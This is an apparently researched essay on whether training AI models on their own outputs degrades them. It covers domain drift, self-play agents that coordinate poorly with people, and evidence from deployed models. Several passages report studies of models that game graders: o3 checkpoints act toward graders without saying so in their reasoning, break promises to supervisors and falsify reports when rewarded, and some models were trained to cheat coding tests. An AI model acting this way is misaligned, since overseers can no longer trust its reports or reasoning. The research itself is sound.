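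Imitating another model's solutions seems riskier than reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models on 40,000 solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. This raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 14.3 to 63.0, far more than reinforcement learning did, but its instruction-following score fell from 66.2 to 22.0. Gemma, which comes from a different family than the model it imitated, got worse on every test outside mathematics. Both models scored zero on two tests, which suggests they stopped giving answers in a usable form rather than losing all the underlying knowledge. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that imitation training on mathematics pushed some unrelated skills below their starting level, while reinforcement learning kept the skills more even.

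### An experiment that would separate the causes

Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues argue in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* that results from studies of collapse are hard to combine because the studies use different measures and test different abilities. The evidence on domain drift has the same problem. Few studies of drift can separate the effect of training on model outputs and the effect of training on only one subject.

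An experiment could do so by training copies of one capable open model on four kinds of data:

- human-written solutions to mathematics problems
- the model's own solutions to the same problems, unchecked
- the model's own solutions to those problems, keeping only those with correct answers
- the model's own checked solutions to problems from many subjects

Every copy would learn by imitation, with the same number of examples and training steps, for at least five generations. The researchers would repeat each arm several times and use models from at least two families, since Qwen and Gemma reacted so differently to the same problems. A second version could add new human data in every generation, as Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues did, to measure how much of any loss remains under more realistic conditions.

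The tests would cover perhaps 20 skills, including factual recall, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Each skill would need many questions. With 100 questions per skill and accuracy near 50%, two models could differ by up to 14 points by chance, assuming their results are independent. Detecting a 3-point change would take about 2,200 questions per skill, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares the models' answers question by question.

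To test for polarization, the researchers would use half the questions to rank the original model's skills from weakest to strongest, and the other half to measure how each skill changed. This keeps lucky or unlucky scores in the ranking from distorting the result. They would report plain accuracy for each skill, because DINA can exaggerate small changes. For a few skills, such as writing discharge summaries, experts would also edit the outputs without knowing which model wrote them.

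If all three mathematics-only arms lost about as much in other subjects, the cause would be narrow training, and who wrote the solutions would matter little. If only the unchecked arm lost more than the human arm, the cause would be uncorrected mistakes, which a verifier can remove. If the checked arm also lost more than the human arm, the third view would have its strongest support, because the checked arm's training answers would all be correct. The fourth arm would then show whether a broader range of problems prevents the losses, or whether the skills that no verifier can check decline anyway.

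## Does training without people make models fit people less well?

Experiments with games show fairly clearly that models trained only with copies of themselves can be very strong and still work badly with people. Language models are first trained on human writing, which probably spares them the worst of this problem, but reinforcement learning can still make them behave in ways their users and developers don't want.

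### Predicting human moves in chess

It is hard to separate a language model's capability from how well it suits the person using it, but researchers can measure the two separately in games. The main studies date from 2019 to 2022, so they no longer show what AI can do, but the distinction between capability and fit still applies.

A chess engine's strength shows in how often it wins, and one measure of its fit with people is how often it predicts the move a person actually made. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used games from the website Lichess to test this. They built nine test sets for players with ratings from about 1100 to 1900, each with roughly 500,000 positions, and compared three kinds of engine:

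- Stockfish searches through possible continuations and judges positions by rules that human experts wrote. The researchers tested 15 versions, each limited to a different search depth.
- Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, which learned by self-play.
- Maia, their own model, uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from human games, and it picks moves without searching ahead.

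Maia predicted human moves much better than the other two. Each of its nine versions also predicted best near the skill level it was trained on, while Leela's accuracy hardly changed with the player's rating. Five years later, *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treated Maia as the state of the art.

The strongest version of Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than the weaker versions did, so weakening an engine doesn't make it play like a weak person. Leela had learned without human games, yet it also predicted people's moves better than the depth-limited Stockfish, whose rules came from human experts. Self-play gave Leela no information about how people at a given level choose their moves, which the human games supplied, but it didn't make Leela's play especially unlike theirs.

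Whether this kind of fit is useful depends on the purpose. A chess tutor needs to know which mistake a student is about to make, but someone who only wants the best move is better off using Stockfish.

### Cooking with a stranger

Cooperation is a harder test, because the result depends on both partners. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The team's score over 400 time steps measures how well they coordinate.

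Some agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. The other agents learned to cook alongside a model that imitated people. To build it, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained the model on half of the recordings. They trained a second model on the other half to serve as the test partner, because testing the agents with the model they had trained with would have been too easy.

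The self-trained agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. With the test partner, they struggled to match even an agent that imitated people, and agents trained with the human model scored much higher than they did. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because a clumsy partner lowers the best score a team can reach. To estimate that best score, the researchers trained another agent with the test partner itself, and the self-trained agents scored well below it.

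The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. The agent trained with the human model did better in most kitchens, and significantly better in some, even though the model was much worse at predicting real people than at predicting the test partner. However, a planning agent that relied on an inaccurate model of its partner sometimes got stuck and scored very poorly.

Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why self-play could produce agents that beat human experts at Go despite this problem. In the competitive game, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and picks a branch where it expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes a perfect partner and picks a branch where it expects 8 points, but both players get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

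Suppose the cooperative game also had a safe branch worth 5 points whatever the partner did. The risky branch is worth 8 − 7e points on average, where e is the chance that the partner makes a mistake, so the agent should choose it only if e is below about 43%. An agent that has only played with expert copies of itself will act as if e were zero.

Copies can also settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the card game Hanabi that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. The hint worked perfectly between those agents, but no person would have understood it straight away.

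Training with more varied partners helps, but how much depends on how they vary. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tested an agent that had trained with a variety of simulated cooks, all trying to score well. When a human partner wanted to make tomato soup, the agent still added onions, which produced mixed soups worth nothing. The simulated cooks had differed in how they made the best soup, but none had simply preferred a different soup.

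*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a more encouraging result. Twenty-five people played with four agents, and in one kitchen they scored higher with the agent trained to handle many different conventions than people did with an expert human partner. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045, or 0.18 after correcting for four agents), but it suggests that training with a well-chosen variety of partners can close much of the gap.

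### A penalty for leaving human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and nobody can keep winning without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019) trained an early agent on more than 150,000 human games, then improved it through self-play.

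An agent called DORA learned to play Diplomacy without any human games. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the full seven-player game, it played poorly with anyone but copies of itself. We would expect this from the two small games above.

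The remedy is to reward an agent for winning but charge it for straying from human play. In its simplest form, the agent chooses the probabilities π(a) of its actions so as to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ),

where Q(a) is the expected value of action a, τ is a model trained to imitate people, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), measures how far the agent's choices are from the imitation's. The best solution is

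π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

This has the same form as the formula for images that users select, with 1/λ in place of the number of rounds. The smaller λ is, the more the agent's choices depend on value rather than on what people would do.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and B raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The agent plays B about 23% of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 94% of the time with λ = 0.02. At that lower value, a strange move that people choose once in 10,000 positions would have to be 14 points better than B for the agent to play it as often.

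If two actions are equally good, the value term cancels and the agent chooses between them in exactly the same proportions as people do. The penalty therefore doesn't weaken the agent when it is choosing among equally good conventions, which is where self-play agents tend to go wrong. When people are consistently mistaken, the penalty makes the agent somewhat weaker, because staying predictable means following some of their mistakes.

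In Diplomacy, at least, the agent may give up very little fit with human play to become stronger. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* describes earlier research in which agents with this penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played much more strongly.

### When only the outcome counts

Language is a set of conventions, and models trained only for results can stop following them. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis and colleagues, trained models to negotiate in English on a large collection of human negotiations. Training them to maximise their goals instead of imitating human sentences made them much better negotiators. But agents rewarded only for outcomes drifted away from English. The conclusion lists making their messages more varied "without diverging from human language" as future work.

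The cause is the same as in Hanabi. If two agents learn together, any code they both understand earns the same reward as English, so they can drift away from English. Holding one agent fixed partly prevents this, because the other must keep using language that the fixed agent understands.

The obvious remedy is the KL penalty, with a language model trained on human text as τ. If a private code and an ordinary sentence lead to the same deal, the agent will use the ordinary sentence. But the penalty preserves wording better than meaning. An agent could use an ordinary sentence such as "I like the hat" to signal something else, and the penalty might hardly increase, because it depends on how probable the sentence is.

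A model's language can drift widely when its reward has no outside standard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, for 600 steps on questions mostly about itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one kind produced hyphenated word salad, and another praised its own draft as "a full Band 10/10". In each of the two versions of the experiment, the runs saw the same prompts in the same order, so small random differences were enough to send the same model in very different directions. Zhong calls this a toy project, and developers wouldn't train a product this way.

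### Can people still read the reasoning?

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, and the clearest sign that this can harm the reasoning is still DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of languages. When Guo and colleagues built R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language, which lowered performance slightly. That drop suggests that mixing languages helped the model a little. Developers can therefore fix a readability problem once they have noticed it, provided they accept some loss of performance.

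A model's reasoning may be readable but still leave out what its actions are aimed at. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested two checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 that had trained with heavy reinforcement learning. The tests were designed to bring out reasoning about graders, the automated processes that score a model's work. The models mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took an action aimed at the grader without mentioning one in its written reasoning.

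Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on its own models. A monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training.

These findings concern whether the text is complete, not whether a person can follow it. A student could understand every line of a solution that omits the model's real reason for choosing it. The examples above don't show whether reinforcement learning generally makes reasoning harder to follow. To find out, we would need to test how well readers follow the reasoning at several points during training.

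### Pleasing the grader

A model that communicates well can still serve its grader instead of its users. A reward-seeking model considers what its grader will reward and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. For example, a model that considers faking a test result but decides against it because a grader would notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and it behaves as intended only while it expects to be caught otherwise.

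Ordinary tests can't detect this, because helping users and getting a high score require the same behavior whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly rewards, the grader influences the model more than users do.

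Most of the preferences concerned trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither choice was better. The researchers measured the gap between the two copies in log-odds,

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂,

where R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader is said to favour it, R₂ is how often it does so when the other party is, and logit R = log(R/(1 − R)).

They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over fictional EU laws grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

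Another experiment gave the model a consequential choice about whether to keep a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the models broke the promise and how much the odds of breaking it differed between the two versions.

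| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. They did make it honest when it believed that honesty would score well, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

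The researchers tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right party in most cases, but for the model trained to please users, three of four tests pointed slightly more to the grader than to users. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model, which had learned its role least well. I would give more weight to how the gaps change during training than to their absolute size, because any bias in the documents should affect every checkpoint.

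The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. Released models also receive safety training, which these checkpoints had not received. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training may teach a reward-seeking model how to satisfy graders instead of changing what it is trying to do, but they didn't test this.

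### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help researchers compare and test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An AI model can earn reward on a task either through a trick specific to that task or by reasoning about the grader, and only practice in reasoning about graders helps on other tasks. In a simplified version, a tenth of what the model learns about graders on any task carries over to every other task. With one task, the two approaches improve at the same speed. With 100 tasks, reasoning about graders improves about 11 times as fast as each task-specific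 trick (1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9).

That result is worrying for anyone who hopes to prevent over-specialised models by training on a wider range of problems. But the argument applies to any habit that is useful everywhere, including arithmetic and careful reading. It predicts reward-seeking only if thinking about the grader earns more reward than thinking about the task. *Physics of RL* also describes its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic.

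### Assistants start from human text

The usual reply to this is that language models, unlike an agent that has only ever cooked with itself, learn from people. They first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then adjust them to human preferences. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT, in which people supply information at every stage. The model first imitates human demonstrations, a second model learns from human comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning then uses the second model's scores to train the first.

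The starting point probably matters a lot. Sinha and colleagues' equation for reinforcement learning showed that the more probable of two equally correct answers gets the larger push. If the human way of doing something is already the most common, training should tend to reinforce it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores similar "rich-get-richer" effects. A language model is much more like the Diplomacy agents that began with human games than like DORA.

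Reinforcement learning can also improve fit if developers reward the right things. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. Its scores rose on related tests in other subjects and on broader alignment benchmarks, as OpenAI had found with its own models. Results on other models were much weaker, and benchmark scores don't establish that the models served people better.

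But the reply fits 2022 better than 2026. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance, with around a million training environments. Developers pretrained one model, Beam, on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, at least 1.7 times as much chip time. These figures overstate how far the model moves from its starting point, because much of the computing power is used to generate attempts.

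The starting model has also changed, because developers now train models on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts whether a base model with hardly any such training still exists. To the extent that earlier models wrote that reasoning, a penalty for moving away from the starting model no longer keeps the new model close to people. τ, which was a model of human play in Diplomacy, may be a model of an older model when the model being trained is a language model. Replacing human comparisons with scores from a model judge removes another source of human information.

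The game results apply best to tasks where success depends on what a person does next, such as tutoring, joint writing or giving advice that someone has to act on. They apply much less to proofs and to programs that only have to pass tests. A correct proof stays correct even if its reader is confused, just as a strong chess move stays strong against a weak opponent. Most problems used in RLVR are of this kind, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how well a model cooperates with people.

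### A test with human partners

To find out whether self-training makes a language model a worse partner, researchers would need a shared task whose outcome software can check. For example, a model could describe a floor plan in written instructions, a partner who can't see the plan could redraw it from them, and software could compare the two drawings.

Four copies of one open model would learn to write the instructions through reinforcement learning. They would differ in their training partner and in whether they pay a penalty for moving away from the original model:

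| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a copy that learns alongside | A | B |
| Partner is a model trained on recordings of people doing the task | C | D |

At regular intervals, each version would write instructions for its training partner and for people new to the task. The original model would take the same test. If about half of the people succeed, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in their success rate would take roughly 400 people per version.

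If version A kept improving with its own copy while people did worse with it than with the original model, starting from human text would not be enough protection. If people did better with A than with the original model, but not as well as with C, self-training would be missing a possible improvement rather than causing damage. If B did as well with people as C, the penalty would be enough to fix the problem. If B did worse than C, developers would need data on how people respond to a model's output, and human-sounding text would not be a substitute.

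In a final round, each person would ask for something the software doesn't check. A colour-blind person, for instance, might ask for instructions that don't mention colours. If later versions of the model ignored such requests more often while their scores kept rising, that would suggest the training was making the model fit people less well.

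## Is there evidence of this in deployed models?

Released models have become more capable overall, so nothing like general collapse has happened. Some have also got worse in ways that users notice, most clearly at writing. Developers certainly train on model outputs, but outsiders can't tell whether that caused the losses, because several other things changed at the same time.

### Model text in the training data

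Some model text enters training data through the web. Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots going back to January 2021, and found signs of AI authorship on a tenth of pages in July 2026. Their detector, Open Pangram, scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and they counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. The count can therefore include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot edited.

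To check the detector, Bestvater and colleagues ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial model from the same company. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, but people wrote most of the pages, so two detectors would agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If both models flagged about the same number of pages, each also flagged only about 63% of the pages that the other did. The result for any single page is therefore unreliable, but the two models gave similar overall percentages.

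The rise in web pages with signs of AI authorship is clearer than their exact share. On .com pages, the share rose from 1.1% in the second half of 2022 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026. Among dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, it was 35% in July 2026. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for newly published websites, using the Internet Archive instead of Common Crawl.

Some of the chatbots' writing habits have also spread, but not all. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between early 2024 and early 2026. Over the same period, a group of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", stayed at about 26 uses per 10,000 words, even though the share of .com pages with signs of AI more than doubled. That growth should have raised the rate, so newer models probably use these words less, or people have learned to delete them.

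Deliberate self-training is probably the more important route, given how much computing power now goes into reinforcement learning. It is much harder to find out how much model-written text goes into pretraining. OpenAI describes the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models as a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens. We can't tell from that description how many of them came from earlier models.

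### Scores keep rising

Models' benchmark scores have kept rising, whereas they should have stalled or fallen if self-training were degrading models in general. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record on this index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, and this acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

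So benchmark scores rose faster just as one form of self-training became more common. That is hard to reconcile with the view that self-training degrades models by default. But it is consistent with the view that self-training improves only what developers measure, because developers measure benchmark scores.

Pretraining loss is a more direct test for model collapse, which by definition makes a model worse at matching the original data. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity (the loss) of the company's base models on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the recent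 model typically gives the right next token a probability about 16% higher than GPT-4 did.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to the 13 models in the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With so few models, the ratio depends on how the trend is drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. Anthropic's loss has also fallen, according to the curve its chief science officer published in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

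People disagree about what caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. For self-training, whether loss rose or fell matters more than how fast it changed. A loop that trained on unchecked outputs and discarded human data should raise loss, but loss fell at both companies.

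Pretraining loss describes the base model, before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made the finished model worse at something. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated from 19 open-weight reasoning models that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year when the base models were equally good, about half the overall rate for open models. Roughly half of the measured progress therefore came from changes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect, and it wouldn't reflect any damage from those changes either. Rare facts can also disappear from a model without a visible change in loss or perplexity.

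### Did models write some of the test code?

A falling loss means less if models wrote part of the text being predicted. OpenAI was already using internal code as test text for GPT-4.5, according to the developer-tools company Weights & Biases. But overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) says the published scores come from OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests the company has changed the set over time. It isn't clear how old the code is or who wrote it. If much of it is recent, models probably wrote some of it, because programmers at AI companies use them heavily.

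In that case, newer models might do well partly because they trained on a lot of similar model-written code. To take an invented and rather extreme example, suppose models wrote 30% of the test code, and loss stays at 0.90 on the human part but falls from 0.90 to 0.40 on the rest. The overall loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.75, which is as large as the whole drop from GPT-4 to the unnamed recent model, even though the newer model would be no better at predicting human code. Perplexity also improved in Guo, Shang and colleagues' story-writing loop as the stories became more alike.

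Ivanov's data are evidence against a related objection, but not against this one. Ord had also argued that a test on code favours recent models because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov found that open models' perplexities on code, web text and other writing were strongly correlated, and that his results hardly depended on which he used. However, he took all his test text from after the models' training cut-offs so that they couldn't have seen it. Model writing is most common in recent web text, so his test sets may have the same fault.

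Capability scores show no sudden acceleration in 2026 to match the one in loss, according to Techkoll's report on a METR note of 5 December. Model-written test code would produce this mismatch, but so would other things. The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, which affects benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss. I think model-written code is unlikely to explain most of the fall in loss, since newer models are plainly better at programming. OpenAI could remove the doubt by reporting loss separately for files that people wrote without AI help.

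### What has got worse

OpenAI has confirmed one case. At a developer town hall, someone asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he answered, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and similar skills, and added that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes much the same remarks.

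Altman was talking about the model family that had just set a record on Epoch AI's index. It had improved on measured skill while losing something users valued, as the third view predicts. Developers' launch claims aren't much help in spotting such losses. A few months earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-5 its "most capable writing collaborator yet" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

In November 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) mentioned several more complaints like these, about how confusingly GPT-6.2 Astra communicates. He quotes a reviewer, Theo Browne, who asked the model to make a new level for a video game. It managed its many subagents (AI agents working under it) fairly well, but two hours in, it stopped to ask Browne which of two internal video files a reviewing agent should write to, which he had no way of knowing. An agent that had mostly worked with other agents might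 well ask such a question, much as the self-trained cooks in Overcooked expected partners who played like themselves. However, one anecdote isn't enough to show that this is why the model asked it.

Progress has also been uneven within programming. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability, and one of them, based on WeirdML V2, showed none. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on tasks of this kind. Models kept improving on them at the old pace, so the skill missed out on a gain but didn't get worse.

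Evidence from professional work points the other way. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on tasks from more than 40 occupations and found that it matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases, a better result than o3's. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its responses were also about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but they measure things people need, and the results improved along with the benchmarks. Such comparisons may become harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's own tests, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

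### Do all models give the same answers?

A loss of variety is harder to notice than bad writing, because each answer may look fine on its own. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known attempt to find such a loss in released models, Jiang and colleagues collected open-ended requests of the sort people really make and compared models' answers. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models gave similar answers. In the paper's main example, models' answers to "write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters.

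Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. (Schaeffer also led *Position*, which argued that researchers exaggerate model collapse.) They analysed the time metaphors in several ways and didn't find two clusters. They also object that *Artificial Hivemind* judged the similarity of answers to the same request against the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe for soup, even if people wrote them all.

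Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues still found some extra similarity after allowing for this, but they leave open whether the effect is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so the models had not lost the ability to give varied answers. Ordinary users may still get similar answers, because most won't think to ask for variety.

Even if similarity between models were well established, it wouldn't show that self-training was the cause. Models could resemble each other because they learned from each other's outputs, as in the experiments by Vu and colleagues. But they also learn from largely the same web pages, and their developers tune them to please similar raters. To separate these causes, we would at least need to know whether models have become more alike as model-written text has spread.

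### Other explanations

Altman's explanation for GPT-5.2, a change in priorities, overlaps with the third view because putting effort into reasoning and code largely means more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is training on the model's own outputs. That training may have damaged the writing, as training on mathematics lowered Qwen3-14B's score for following instructions. Or OpenAI may have spent too little time on writing, in which case more work on it should fix the problem without making reasoning worse. If the training did the damage, there may be a trade-off between writing and reasoning.

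The difference could also come from the base model, and OpenAI's loss record makes this explanation fairly plausible. Don't Worry About the Vase argues from that record that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, because it was larger, so users were comparing GPT-5.2 with a model that had a stronger base. A large base model may well write better because it has absorbed more human text, in which case self-training isn't needed to explain the difference.

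A company might choose a smaller base model to save money, and cost can also affect which model a person gets. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a router sent most questions to a faster model and only the harder ones to a model that reasons at length. Once users reached a limit, ChatGPT switched them to a "mini" version. Some users may therefore have been right that ChatGPT got worse during the day, even though no model had changed.

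Tuning a model to people's preferences can also make it worse. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company has since reduced flattery, but it acknowledges that doing so can lower user satisfaction. This kind of tuning is closely related to self-training, but the harm has a different cause. The human judgments rewarded the wrong behavior, so adding more of them wouldn't help.

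### What developers could test

Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart because they don't know what share of the training data came from models, how developers filtered that data, or how the model would have turned out without it. Developers know the share and the filtering, and they could train a version without the data to compare. They also keep checkpoints from different stages of training, so OpenAI could narrow down the causes of GPT-5.2's writing problems without training a new model from scratch.

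Experienced readers would compare writing from different checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced which. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers would first briefly train those of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 on the same small set of human-written answers. About 800 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 55% to 45% preference between two checkpoints.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
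|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's base model already writes worse than GPT-4.5's | A weaker base model |
| Writing gets worse during reinforcement learning on code and reasoning | Damage from training on the model's own checked outputs |
| Writing gets worse during tuning on people's ratings | Preferences that reward the wrong qualities |
| Writing never gets worse, but improves less than GPT-4.5's did | Neglect |

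More than one of these explanations could be true, and the size of the drop in writing quality at each stage would show how much each mattered. If writing got worse during reinforcement learning, OpenAI could repeat that stage with some added writing tasks graded by people. If the model's writing then recovered and its reasoning didn't suffer, that would mean the narrow choice of tasks was to blame, and that learning from its own outputs need not harm a model's writing.

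Comparing checkpoints can't show the effect of model-written web pages, because those pages are in the data from the start. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train two medium-sized models on the same crawl, but in one training set replace the pages that a detector flags with human-written pages on the same subjects. Both models would then go through identical later training, and readers would compare them in the same way. The detector would miss some model text, so the experiment would probably understate any difference. A group outside the large companies could also run the experiment, using an open model such as OLMo-3, whose developers publish its training data.

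Along with the results, developers could publish the approximate share of model-written text at each stage of training and say whether it was checked by a verifier, a model judge or people, or not checked at all. That would reveal few trade secrets, and it would let researchers see whether models trained on more unchecked text have lost more, which nobody outside the companies can currently find out.

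## Measurements that would show skill and usefulness diverging

To find out whether self-training raises test scores while making a model less useful, researchers would have to measure test scores and usefulness in the same models. They would also need a comparison model that trained just as long on human data. Existing studies meet only some of these requirements. Bhandari and Lingthep's biomedical study had a human-data control but no doctors' judgments. Physicians' edits were available in the study of medical records, but it had no such control.

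### The arms and the sealed test set

A study could train copies of one open model in three ways:

- The control arm imitates new human-written examples in every generation.
- The unchecked arm imitates its own unfiltered outputs and discards all earlier data.
- The checked arm keeps the human data it started with and adds its own outputs that pass a verifier.

All three arms would get the same number of examples and training steps. Jiao and Xiong (2026) matched their arms this way in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, so that only the data differed when they compared ways of selecting synthetic data. The control needs new human examples because a model trained repeatedly on the same ones may overfit, which would make the loops look better than they are.

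Each arm also needs several runs. If scores from runs of the same arm have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two arms with one run each has a standard error of 4.2 points. Testing the models on more people or questions can't reduce that error, but using five runs per arm reduces it to 1.9 points.

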